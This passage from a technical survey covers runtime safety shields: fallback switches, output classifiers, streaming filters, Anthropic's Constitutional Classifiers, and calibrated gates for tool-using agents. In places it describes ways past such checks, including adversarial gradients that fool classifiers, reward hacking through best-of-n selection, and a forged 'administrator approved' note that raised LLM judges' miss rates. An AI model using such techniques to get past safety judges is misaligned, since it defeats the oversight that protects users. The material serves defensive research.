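If the equations of motion are unknown, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, learn a model of the machine from data and estimate the model's uncertainty. Their switch accepts an action only if the fallback could still recover with probability at least 1 − ε. The permitted risks add up over the run. For the simulated robot Hopper, ε was 0.0001 over 1,000 steps, so the lower bound on the probability of a safe run was 90 per cent. The bound requires accurate uncertainty estimates.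 Safety violations occurred early in training, when the estimates were still poor, but by the end there were none in any of ten tasks.

On Hopper, however, the switch selected the fallback at every step. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but without the learned controller ever acting. The fallback was a simple linear controller, and the region in which it could be verified was too small for the learned controller to be used.

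### Fallbacks for text and images

A content generator can fall back in ways a vehicle cannot, by returning a fixed refusal or a blank image, or by discarding the draft and starting again. These options remain available however bad the draft becomes, as long as nobody has received any part of it. Every unreleased draft is therefore recoverable, and the switch does not have to act until the output is finished.

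Sha illustrates this kind of check with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast one rearrange the list, then check that the result is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. A separate safeguard stops the fast program from adding, deleting or changing items, so it can't pass the check by returning a different sorted list. The system then sorts correctly whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that control commands, unlike sorting, often have no correct answer to compare with, so the switch has to evaluate the state they lead to.

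Let c be a classifier that scores a generator's outputs, with c(y) ≥ 0 if output y is acceptable, and let r be a refusal with c(r) ≥ 0. A program that returns y when c(y) ≥ 0 and r otherwise can never return an output that the classifier rejects. As with rejection sampling, this guarantee about the classifier's verdict on the finished output holds on every run, and steering at every step cannot give a stronger one. A steering method that lacks the guarantee, such as the linearised filter of Gadginmath and colleagues, can gain it from a final check that returns a blank image when the output fails.

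However, steering can increase the share of requests that receive a real answer. If only 1 per cent of drafts pass the check, a system that allows ten attempts per request will still refuse 90 per cent of requests. Rejection sampling found no acceptable trajectory in the river task of Morales and colleagues, so a final check alone would almost always return the fallback there.

A refusal that passes the classifier can still do harm. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that a reply that misses the urgency of a situation may seem dismissive and make a person's anxiety worse. A fixed refusal could have that effect on someone in crisis. In 1995, Sha and colleagues made the safety controller optional because a machine that does no damage when it fails does not need one. That reasoning applies to a text generator only where giving no answer is harmless.

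### When a final check comes too late

Ramnauth and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms give stronger guarantees when they are part of the loop that selects actions. They contrast this with the common practice of generating a response, scoring it and then blocking or rewriting it. They stress that in robotics, a shield intervenes before the unsafe action happens.

A final check on an unreleased response also meets that standard. A token affects nobody until the response is sent, so sending is the relevant action. Their argument is right when part of the output takes effect before the rest exists. A robot arm has already moved by the time a program could review the whole movement, and a user has already read the earlier messages in a conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues worry particularly about conversations that drift even though each reply is acceptable on its own, and a check on the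 latest message cannot take back the earlier ones.

| Output | When it takes effect | Fallback | Check needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, or text held back until complete | On release | Blank image or refusal | One check at the end |
| Streamed text | As each token appears | Stop writing | Every prefix before the user sees it |
| Conversation | With each message | Redirect or end it | Each message in the context of the earlier ones |
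| Moving vehicle | With each movement | Brake | A simulation of the fallback before each movement |

Streamed text, which appears on the screen as the model writes it, falls between a held-back response and a moving vehicle. The fallback is to stop, which leaves the text already shown on the screen. Under the recoverability rule, the filter therefore shows the next token only if the text would still be acceptable if it ended there. This check needs no lookahead. If the text reaches "My colleague's home address is", the filter can stop there and leave the answer truncated, whereas a filter that always had to continue could get stuck.

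Checking every prefix guarantees that each one passed the classifier before it appeared. But the classifier may detect a harmful text only after several sentences, and stopping cannot remove what the user has already read. Suppose a 400-token answer is generated at 50 tokens per second, and the classifier first flags it at token 300. A streaming filter will already have shown the user 299 tokens. Checking only the finished answer would have shown none of them, but it would make every user wait eight seconds for the first word.

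A buffer is a compromise. If the display runs 50 tokens behind the model, the user waits one extra second, and the filter can withhold the last 50 tokens generated before it flags the response. The delay also helps when the classifier is slow. Without a buffer, if the classifier runs 20 tokens behind the display, 20 unchecked tokens reach the user before it can stop the response, much as the car keeps moving while the fallback takes over.

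### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, uses classifiers that can stop a response while the model is writing it. They mainly target requests for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation. An early prototype withstood thousands of hours of expert testing but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts* reports that this version needed 23.7 per cent more computing.

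The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each response together with the conversation that led to it, since a harmful response can look harmless on its own. It uses two stages to save computation. The first is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already computes while writing. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's score. According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, about 5.5 per cent of exchanges reach the second stage, where the probe's score is weighted at 55 per cent and the classifier's at 45 per cent.

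This arrangement uses one fortieth of the computing needed to run the full exchange classifier on everything. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1 per cent. The refusal rate on real traffic was 0.05 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for the first generation. The system was also the most robust that Anthropic tested, in over 1,700 hours of expert testing with about 198,000 attempts. But the second stage examines only what the probe passes on, so it cannot stop a harmful response that the probe misses.

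Anthropic also uses a milder fallback than refusal, downgrading the service when classifiers flag a biology question to its model Claude Fable 5. In August 2026, Anthropic adjusted the classifiers to better distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones, which reduced these downgrades by 85 per cent in its own tests, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic still restricts requests involving specialised biological research and drug development.

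A check that runs after the response is too late to stop it, but can alert human reviewers to a user who is likely to return. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation immediately after it responds. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, this flags 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. That false-positive rate suits review better than blocking, because blocking would interrupt 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, 20 times the refusal rate of *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

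Any such shield protects only the traffic that passes through it. In the 1995 Simplex design, the new controller could communicate with the rest of the system only through the safety unit, so it could not bypass the switch. By contrast, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company left its bioweapon classifiers off for 11 months of exchanges between its models and contractors.

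## Rejecting and steering with the same fallible classifier

A shield can reject the outputs that a classifier flags, or steer them until the classifier accepts them. Either method can guarantee that every returned output passes the classifier, but even with the same classifier, the two can differ greatly in the share of returned outputs that are unsafe.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 5 per cent of them unsafe. The classifier misses 10 per cent of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the safe ones.

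| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs (500) | 50 | 450 |
| Safe outputs (9,500) | 9,310 | 190 |

Rejection discards the 640 flagged outputs. Of the 9,360 that remain, 50 (0.53 per cent) are unsafe. Drawing replacements until one passes for each discarded output does not change the expected unsafe share, because accepted replacements come from the same distribution as the outputs that passed.

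A steering shield keeps all 10,000 outputs and moves the 640 flagged ones until the classifier accepts them. If the safe outputs among these stay safe and half of the unsafe ones remain unsafe, the result contains 225 + 50 = 275 unsafe outputs, or 2.75 per cent, about five times the share under rejection.

The figure of one half is only an illustration, but steering would have to make more than 99 per cent of the 450 unsafe outputs safe to match rejection. The 640 replacements that rejection draws contain only about 3.4 unsafe outputs on average.

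Better detection hardly helps steering. If the classifier missed only 5 per cent of unsafe outputs, rejection would leave 0.27 per cent unsafe, while steering would still leave 2.6 per cent. Even if it missed none, steering would leave 2.5 per cent. The classifier's error rates describe outputs that the model produces without steering, whereas steering uses the classifier's score to shape new outputs.

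### Why a gradient finds the classifier's mistakes

A barrier filter computes the smallest change that raises the score enough. An adversarial attack, a barely visible change meant to fool a classifier, solves almost the same problem. If h measures the distance to a wall, the smallest sufficient change moves the robot away from the wall, but if h is a learned score, that change may raise the score and leave the content as it was.

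Such a change can be too small to see because it is spread over many numbers. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, here between 0 and 1. If the score has to rise by 1 and its gradient has length 1, the filter moves the image by a distance of 1. Spread evenly, that is 1/√196,608, or 0.0023 per number, about half a level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Later denoising steps may remove some of these changes, since they pull the draft back toward natural images, but a filter that stays active to the end will keep raising the score again.

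High accuracy does not guarantee that a classifier will steer well. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) proves that a classifier's predicted probabilities can be almost perfect while its gradient, which is used for steering, is badly wrong. The construction multiplies the true probability by 1 + δ sin(nx), which adds a ripple of height δ and frequency n. The prediction error depends on the height, but the ripple's steepest slope is about nδ. If δ = 1/n, the height shrinks toward zero as n grows, while the steepest slope stays about the same.

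They tested this with points made of 50 numbers, where the probability of the desired label was 0.5 + 0.3 tanh(x₁), which depends only on the first number. As n rose from 10 to 1,000, the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.343. With a taller ripple, δ = 1/√n, the divergence still fell, from about 0.02 to 0.002, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to 300. At x₁ = 0, the logarithm of the true probability has a slope of 0.6, and even the smaller ripple adds anything between −1 and 1 to that slope, so the guidance points the wrong way on part of every wave.

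The problem goes away if the classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities. Sahu and colleagues prove that a KL divergence of ε² then limits the mean squared gradient error to roughly dε, where d is the number of dimensions. This bound shrinks slowly, since the divergence has to fall a hundredfold for the bound to fall tenfold, but they also show that no better rate in ε is possible. They caution that typical deep networks may not meet some of the smoothness conditions.

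Steering can overshoot even when the score is exactly right. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) studies guidance toward a high reward r, which aims to make each output e^(λr) times as likely as before, up to rescaling. The exact push averages over all the finished outputs a draft could lead to, giving most weight to those with a high reward. Programs usually estimate this average from a few samples, often only one. With one sample, the expected push weights every possible outcome by its ordinary probability, including distant ones where the reward is steep, so the push is too strong.

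For example, suppose the outputs follow a Gaussian, the reward is minus the squared distance from a target, and λ times the variance is 1. Exact guidance would move the mean 67 per cent of the way to the target and shrink the variance to 33 per cent of its original value. Guidance with one sample moves the mean 108 per cent of the way and shrinks the variance to 14 per cent, according to the formulas of Dandapanthula and Boffi. Adding samples reduces the error very slowly. Weakening the guidance early in the run and restoring its full strength by the end requires no extra computation, and it corrects the error exactly in simple Gaussian cases.

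They also describe a case where gradient steering has no effect. Outputs fall into two equally likely groups, and the reward is lower by a fixed amount in one of them. Because the reward is constant within each group, its gradient is zero, and half of the guided outputs still end up in the lower-reward group. Generating n outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward fails only if all n are in that group, so with five outputs it succeeds 97 per cent of the time. A steering shield would be equally ineffective if its classifier gave every unsafe image nearly the same low score.

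### Measured exploitation

The most direct evidence comes from deliberate attacks. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) describes an attack that generated images of known classes, then adjusted the noise that produced 1,179 of them to fool an image classifier. Most of the adjusted images got past the classifier. A steering shield follows the same kind of gradient, although it isn't designed to deceive.

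Other measurements come from fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights to raise a learned score. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, a network that predicts how much people will like an image. They scored the results with two other preference networks not used in training, PickScore and ImageReward. Draft-LV and AlignProp are existing fine-tuning methods.

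| Method | HPSv2.1 (optimised) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| Draft-LV | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| Draft-LV, flattened reward | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |

Both ordinary methods raised the optimised score while PickScore fell slightly. On a second set of prompts, AlignProp lowered PickScore more clearly, from 20.55 to 20.21. This exploitation is mild, since ImageReward rose in every case. Two stronger methods in the same paper, ReFL and DRTune, raised all three scores, so optimising a learned score does not always exploit it.

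The flattened reward is a cheap way to make a score more robust. Instead of r(x), the program maximises the lowest score within a small distance ρ of the image, which it approximates as

r(x − ρ ∇r/|∇r|)

An image on a narrow spike of the score gains little from this version, because the score just beside the spike is low. Kim and Sim apply a similar perturbation to the model's weights. Together, the two changes raised all three scores for both methods. Kim and Sim also found that PickScore tended to be lower when the score was steeper around the generated images during training, with a correlation of −0.80. Both quantities change during training, so the correlation alone proves little. The comparison in the table is better evidence, but it relies on learned judges, and the accompanying human study had only 17 participants.

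Two other papers found limits to optimisation. In *Explore or Converge?* (2026), a method designed to resist exploitation held up until an aesthetics score reached about 7, after which other quality measures declined slightly. *FewStepRL* (2026) reports that in some runs, methods with larger gains in the optimised score also lost more on measures not used in training. Each of its results comes from a single run.

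Guidance during sampling adds another difficulty because the classifier must judge noisy drafts. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a face classifier on clean photographs and another on photographs with added noise. The clean-trained version's accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the noising steps, and its gradient changed abruptly between neighbouring steps. The noise-trained version remained stable. Applying the clean-trained version to a prediction of the finished image restored much of its accuracy, but its gradient was still less stable than the noise-trained version's until the program also averaged it over many steps.

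The noise-trained classifier that Vaeth and colleagues call robust resists random noise, which is a weaker property than resisting attack. Random noise in 196,608 dimensions almost never points in the one direction that fools a classifier, but a gradient does. Adversarial training attacks the classifier during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses such a classifier for guidance. It cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can take almost any form without affecting its accuracy. It also cites earlier findings that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers match what people see as the features of a class. A shield that follows the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier is therefore more likely to change the content along with the score, but adversarial training gives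 no proof that it will.

Rejection would not have prevented the failures that Gadginmath and colleagues saw with classifier and CLIP barriers, because the unsafe samples had good scores.

### From the unshielded to the shielded distribution

An operator usually knows the classifier's error rates on the model's ordinary outputs. To see what these rates imply about the shielded outputs, let P now be the unshielded distribution, Q the shielded one, and A the set of unsafe outputs that the classifier accepts. In the example, P(A) is 5 per cent times 10 per cent, or 0.005. Both shields return only accepted outputs, so Q(A) is the total share of shielded outputs that are unsafe.

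The most useful fact would be a limit on the density ratio. If the shield makes no output more than M times as likely as before, then adding up over the outputs in A gives

Q(A) ≤ M · P(A)

Rejection divides the probability of every accepted output by the acceptance rate of 0.936, so M is 1.07 and the bound of 0.53 per cent is exact. In the steering example, Q(A) is 5.5 times P(A), so M must be at least 5.5. If a filter moves outputs exactly onto the boundary of the accepted set, no finite M exists, because the boundary had probability zero before filtering.

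If a program generates n outputs and returns one, chosen by any rule, that output can be in A only if at least one of the n is. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − P(A))ⁿ, which is at most n · P(A). When P(A) is 0.5 per cent, it is 4.9 per cent for ten draws and 39 per cent for 100. Selecting from many draws can therefore exploit a classifier too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which picking the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of candidates must eventually make the results worse if the score is imperfect, and proposes a way of tuning the number of candidates. An agent that tries many candidate actions against one judge runs a similar risk.

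A bound on the KL divergence says much less. Write a for P(A) and b for Q(A). Sorting all outputs into two groups, those in A and the rest, cannot increase the divergence, so

KL(Q‖P) ≥ b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

The right-hand side equals b ln(1/a) + (1 − b) ln(1/(1 − a)) minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability b. The second term is never negative, and the entropy is at most ln 2. Hence

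Q(A) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/P(A))

With a divergence of 0.5 and P(A) = 0.005, the bound is 1.193/5.298, or about 0.23. Solving the first inequality numerically lowers it only to 0.18. The divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it allows a small set of outputs to become dozens of times as likely. To bring the bound down to 1 per cent at the same divergence, P(A) would have to be about 10⁻²⁴, and no test on real outputs could establish a probability that small.

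| What is known about the shield | Highest possible share of unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| It rejects flagged outputs | 0.53% |
| It makes no output more than 5.5 times as likely | 2.75% |
| It returns one of ten draws | 4.9% |
| Its KL divergence is at most 0.5 | 18% |
| It returns only accepted outputs | 100% |

A smaller divergence would not guarantee a lower unsafe share. Any shield that returns only accepted outputs has a divergence of at least −ln 0.936, or 0.066. A divergence of 0.089 is close to that minimum, but it already allows an unsafe share of 2.75 per cent, which matches the steering example and is five times the share under rejection.

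### Conformal thresholds

Conformal calibration turns a set of labelled examples into a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the miss rate. The method records the classifier's safety score for each of n unsafe outputs and accepts a new output only if it scores above all of them. It assumes that the examples and the next unsafe output are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 items is equally likely. The probability of a miss, in which that unsafe output is accepted, is then at most 1/(n + 1). If the threshold is instead the j-th highest score, the probability is at most j/(n + 1).

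The guarantee needs no assumption about how the classifier works, but a useless classifier produces a threshold that blocks almost everything. Too few unsafe examples can have the same effect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested 23 language models as judges of instructions to an AI agent, using 97 legitimate instructions and 35 attack goals. Each calibration used half of the data. With a permitted miss rate of 5 per cent, every judge's threshold blocked everything, because that guarantee requires at least 19 unsafe examples and each calibration had only 17 or 18. At 10 per cent, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of attacks but blocked 78 per cent of legitimate instructions. A guaranteed miss rate of 0.1 per cent would require 999 unsafe examples.

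The stated miss rate is also an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. With 19 examples and a 5 per cent guarantee, the chance that a particular threshold misses more than 10 per cent is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent.

Rejection fits the assumption because it applies the threshold to fresh draws from P, but steering does not. The unsafe outputs that a steering shield returns have all been pushed above the threshold, so they are not exchangeable with the unsafe outputs in the calibration set. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of replacing a policy known to be safe with an optimised but untested one. It uses data from the safe policy to decide how far the new one may depart from it, and proves that the risk stays within a user-chosen limit, even with finite data. This approach controls the change of distribution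 itself, which a threshold on the score does not.

A simpler remedy is to have people label a sample of the steering shield's outputs. If they examine 1,000 and find none unsafe, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the unsafe share is below 0.3 per cent. The classifier cannot do this labelling, because the shield only produces outputs that the classifier accepts. The result is no longer valid once the operator changes the shield or users start to send different prompts.

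Attackers can also undermine rejection by deliberately changing the prompts. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt that produces unsafe outputs 95 per cent of the time, and the classifier misses 90 per cent of those. If it still wrongly rejects 2 per cent of safe outputs, about 95 per cent of the accepted outputs are unsafe. The earlier figure of 0.53 per cent holds only for the earlier prompts.

Ray also tested an attack that adds a 16-token note to the text the judge reads, claiming that an administrator had approved the request. The note raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges. Ray proves that if attacks can raise the miss rate by at most η, a threshold calibrated to δ on ordinary data has a miss rate of at most δ + η for a single decision. With δ = 0.05 and η = 0.2, this bound is 25 per cent. Calibrating to δ − η instead would restore the original guarantee,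 but only if η is smaller than δ. It also requires proof that no permitted attack raises the miss rate by more than η, which trying out attacks can't provide because an untried attack might raise it further.

### Certified robustness

For small changes to an image, such an upper limit can exist. Randomised smoothing, the technique that inspired the flattened reward of Kim and Sim, classifies many copies of an input with added Gaussian noise and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all noisy copies gets the winning verdict, then no change smaller than

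R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a Gaussian falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.58. In practice a program estimates p from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence.

For a steering shield, the certificate means that a flagged image must move by at least R before the classifier accepts it, but it does not ensure that steering changes the right thing. A radius of 0.58 would not rule out acceptance after the invisible change of length 1 described earlier. Turning one pixel from black to white is also outside the radius, at length √3, or 1.73. Both steering and an attacker can move an image much further than that from its original. Text has no comparable notion of a small change, since inserting "not" alters one word and reverses the meaning.

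The certificate holds even when the classifier's verdict is wrong. If the classifier accepts an unsafe image by a wide margin, the certificate proves only that it would accept all the nearby images too. Likewise, the margin that Singh and colleagues add for a smooth copy of a classifier protects only the original classifier's verdict.

### Verified neural barriers

In robotics, engineers sometimes train a neural network as the barrier function because no formula is known for the states from which the machine can still avoid a collision. They can then try to prove that the network meets the barrier condition at every state in a region, which testing individual states cannot do. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) does this by bounding the network and the machine's dynamics above and below with linear functions. If the condition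 holds in the worst case those bounds allow, it holds for the network. The method handled much larger networks than tools based on general logic solvers.

The proof needs equations for the dynamics, and it gets harder as the number of state variables grows. Linear bounds are accurate only over small regions, so a verifier may have to divide the state space into cells. Six variables with 20 intervals each give 64 million cells. A small image has 196,608 numbers, and halving the range of each would give 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells.

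Such a proof is also less useful for a sampler, because no motor limits the corrections a diffusion shield can make. A verifier would still need to check that the set where h is non-negative contains only safe states. For a robot, it can check this against a map of the obstacles, but for harmful images it has only the labelled examples, so it would be comparing the classifier with the data used to train it.

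### Disputed labels

All these methods take the labels as given. Tran and colleagues get theirs from human annotators or other classifiers, so any theorem relies on that source's definition of "unsafe". Annotators do not always agree, and Ray cites a 2026 analysis of agent guards by Turan that found only moderate agreement about which cases are risky.

Disagreement over which outputs are unsafe can change the result more than the classifier's measured errors do. In the original example, suppose a second group of reviewers considers another 100 of the 10,000 outputs unsafe, all of which the first group labelled safe and the classifier accepts. By the second group's standard, rejection leaves 150 unsafe outputs among 9,360, or 1.6 per cent, three times the original 0.53 per cent. A conformal threshold would not reveal this, because the disputed outputs were never in the set of unsafe examples.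 Collecting more labels from the first group would only make the original estimate more precise. An operator can instead calibrate separately to each group's labels and adopt the stricter threshold, but this blocks outputs that the first group considers harmless.

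## Shields for tool-using agents with learned judges

A language-model agent that sends email, moves money or deletes files takes many actions in one task, some of which it cannot undo. A classifier's error rate on single actions does not give the risk of the whole task, because risks add up and each action changes what the agent can do next. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, were building shields for sequences of actions before language-model agents became common.

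### Computing a shield

They usually model a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state. That probability depends only on the current state and action.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the task as a game in which the environment may make the worst possible move at every turn. The shield permits an action only if the agent could still avoid every unsafe state afterwards. This resembles the recoverability rule of a Simplex design, except that the computation also finds the fallback. The shield can either list the permitted actions before the agent chooses or replace a forbidden choice afterwards.

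Such a shield forbids any action that carries even a tiny chance of unavoidable harm, which can leave the agent with almost no permitted actions. A probabilistic shield instead keeps the chance of harm below a set limit. One way to compute it is to find how likely harm would be if an agent chose the worst of the permitted actions at every step, and to forbid more actions until that probability is within the limit.

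Suppose a file store has three states: locked, unlocked and harmed. In the locked state, the agent can unlock the store. In the unlocked state, it can write, which causes harm with probability 0.02, or delete, which causes harm with probability 0.2. Harm is permanent, but if none occurs, the store locks again. The agent can also do nothing.

Let Vₖ(s) be the worst-case probability of harm within k more actions from state s. It is 1 in the harmed state. Elsewhere V₀ is 0, and

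Vₖ(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where the maximum is over permitted actions a and the sum is over next states s′. From the unlocked state with three actions left, deleting gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, because the agent has time to unlock the store and delete again.

| Actions left | Locked, all permitted | Unlocked, all permitted | Locked, no deleting | Unlocked, no deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
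| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0396 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.0396 | 0.0396 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.488 | 0.0396 | 0.0588 |
| 6 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.0588 | 0.0588 |

If the store starts locked, the task lasts four actions and the risk budget is 0.05, the shield only needs to forbid deletion. In a six-action task, the agent can write three times, which raises the risk to 0.0588. The shield must then also forbid writing or count the writes.

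### Why limiting each step does not limit the total

Early probabilistic shields did not compute this total. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) rates each action by the probability of harm if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action available, with δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. In Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, agents with this shield learned faster and broke the safety rule less often.

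*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a shield can exceed a limit on total risk. In its example, an agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can choose a safe step or one with a 10 per cent chance of harm. The last state carries an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. Taking one optional risk brings the total to 19 per cent, and taking both brings it to 27.1 per cent. If the limit is 20 per cent, the agent may take either risk but not both. A shield with δ = 0.5 permits both, because it compares each action only with the safest option from the current state and does not count the risk already taken.

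The rule can also be too strict. In the file store, doing nothing carries no risk, so any positive δ forbids all writes. A variant permits any action that adds at most a fixed amount of risk. If that amount is 0.05, the agent may write any number of times, and after 100 writes the probability of harm is 87 per cent.

Even a shield that remembers the past cannot always determine whether an agent complies with a limit on harm. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B, where it can either act safely or take an action that is certain to cause harm, and the probability of harm must not exceed 50 per cent. An agent that would cause harm in only one room stays within the limit, but one that would do so in both exceeds it. When the agent chooses the harmful action in A, the shield cannot determine what it would have done in B. Permitting the action in both rooms lets the probability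 of harm reach 100 per cent, while forbidding it in either room interferes with an agent that would have complied. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some MDP has no shield that always keeps to the limit and never interferes with a compliant agent.

Their practical answer is to decide in advance which risks to permit. The program starts by permitting only the safest actions, then goes through logged behaviour. It permits a logged choice after the same history if the worst-case total stays within the limit. It can also learn while the agent runs, but it may change the permissions only between episodes. If it changed them during an episode, it could permit harm in A whenever the coin led to A and in B whenever the coin led to B.

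The following results are for a simulated delivery drone with 1,859 states, controlled by an agent that ignores safety. The limit on crashes is 20 per cent.

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Proposed actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| No avoidable risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed extra risk per action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from logs in advance | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built between episodes | 16.0% | 53.8% |

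Heck and colleagues tested shields in four environments, the largest with about 87,000 states, using three agents and three risk limits in each. The shield that allowed a fixed extra risk per action exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 cases. The new shields never exceeded it, but the proof requires exact transition probabilities.

The coin problem becomes solvable if the agent declares its plans. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the agent has a risk budget and must assign a budget to each possible next state before it acts. The average of these budgets may not exceed the current budget, and a harmed state always requires a budget of 1. The probability of harm is therefore at most the initial budget, by the same averaging argument as for supermartingale certificates. In the coin example, the agent can assign a budget of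 1 to room A and 0 to room B, which averages to 0.5.

In the file store, a budget of 0.05 falls to 0.031 after one harmless write and to 0.011 after two. A third write needs 0.02, so the shield doesn't let the agent choose it with probability 1, however long the task lasts. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this kind of shield allows all and only the safe ways of behaving. If the transition probabilities are estimated from data, "safe" means safe under the worst probabilities that are plausible given the data, and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

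Some methods replace the transition model with a neural network that predicts risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains one to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely, because earlier shields of this type looked only a few steps ahead. The guarantee of *ProSh* (2025) depends on how accurate its network is.

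### From known states to language-model agents

All these calculations assume that the current state and the set of unsafe states are known. For an agent that works with text, both can be uncertain. Three papers from 2026 address this uncertainty in different ways. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray) uses a language model to judge each proposed action. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues) derives what a gate must guarantee if the agent may make any number of proposals. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei) computes a shield from an agent's logs.

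| | Ray | Wan and colleagues | Baheri and Wei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is unsafe? | People label the calibration examples, and a language model judges new actions | The designer supplies the acceptable actions for every state | Engineers choose the facts that define a state and mark some states unsafe |
| Does the bound hold for any agent? | No, its unsafe proposals must resemble the calibration examples | Yes, if it can act only through the gate | Yes, if it can act only through the shield and the environment stays the same |
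| Tests | 132 instructions, and 949 episodes per setting with one small agent | None | A 49-cell grid and a file system with 96 state–action pairs |

### A gate with a fallible judge

An ordinary program can enforce some rules without a judge, such as a daily spending limit or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. A gate that acts before each action cannot enforce a rule such as "a confirmation must follow every payment", because it has to allow or block the payment before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come, and it cannot reverse the payment later. A ban on emailing private data to strangers is enforceable in principle, but it depends on recognising private data, which Ray's judge sometimes fails to do.

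A stricter threshold on the judge's score misses fewer violations but blocks more legitimate actions. In one of Ray's simulations, the scores of legitimate actions follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and those of violations a Gaussian with mean 2.5, both with standard deviation 1. The trade-off is then as follows:

| Violations missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
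| 0.25% | 62% |

Neyman and Pearson showed that no other rule based on the same score can do better. An operator can improve the trade-off only by giving the judge more information or using a better judge.

Ray's certificate uses conformal calibration to limit the risk of a whole episode. For an episode of up to H proposals with a permitted total risk of δ, the threshold for each proposal must keep the miss rate at δ/H. With 20 proposals and a total risk of 5 per cent, the miss rate per proposal is 0.25 per cent. The simulated judge would then block 62 per cent of legitimate actions, and the calibration would need at least 399 examples of violations. Calibrating on whole episodes removes the division by H, but requires recorded episodes that resemble those in deployment.

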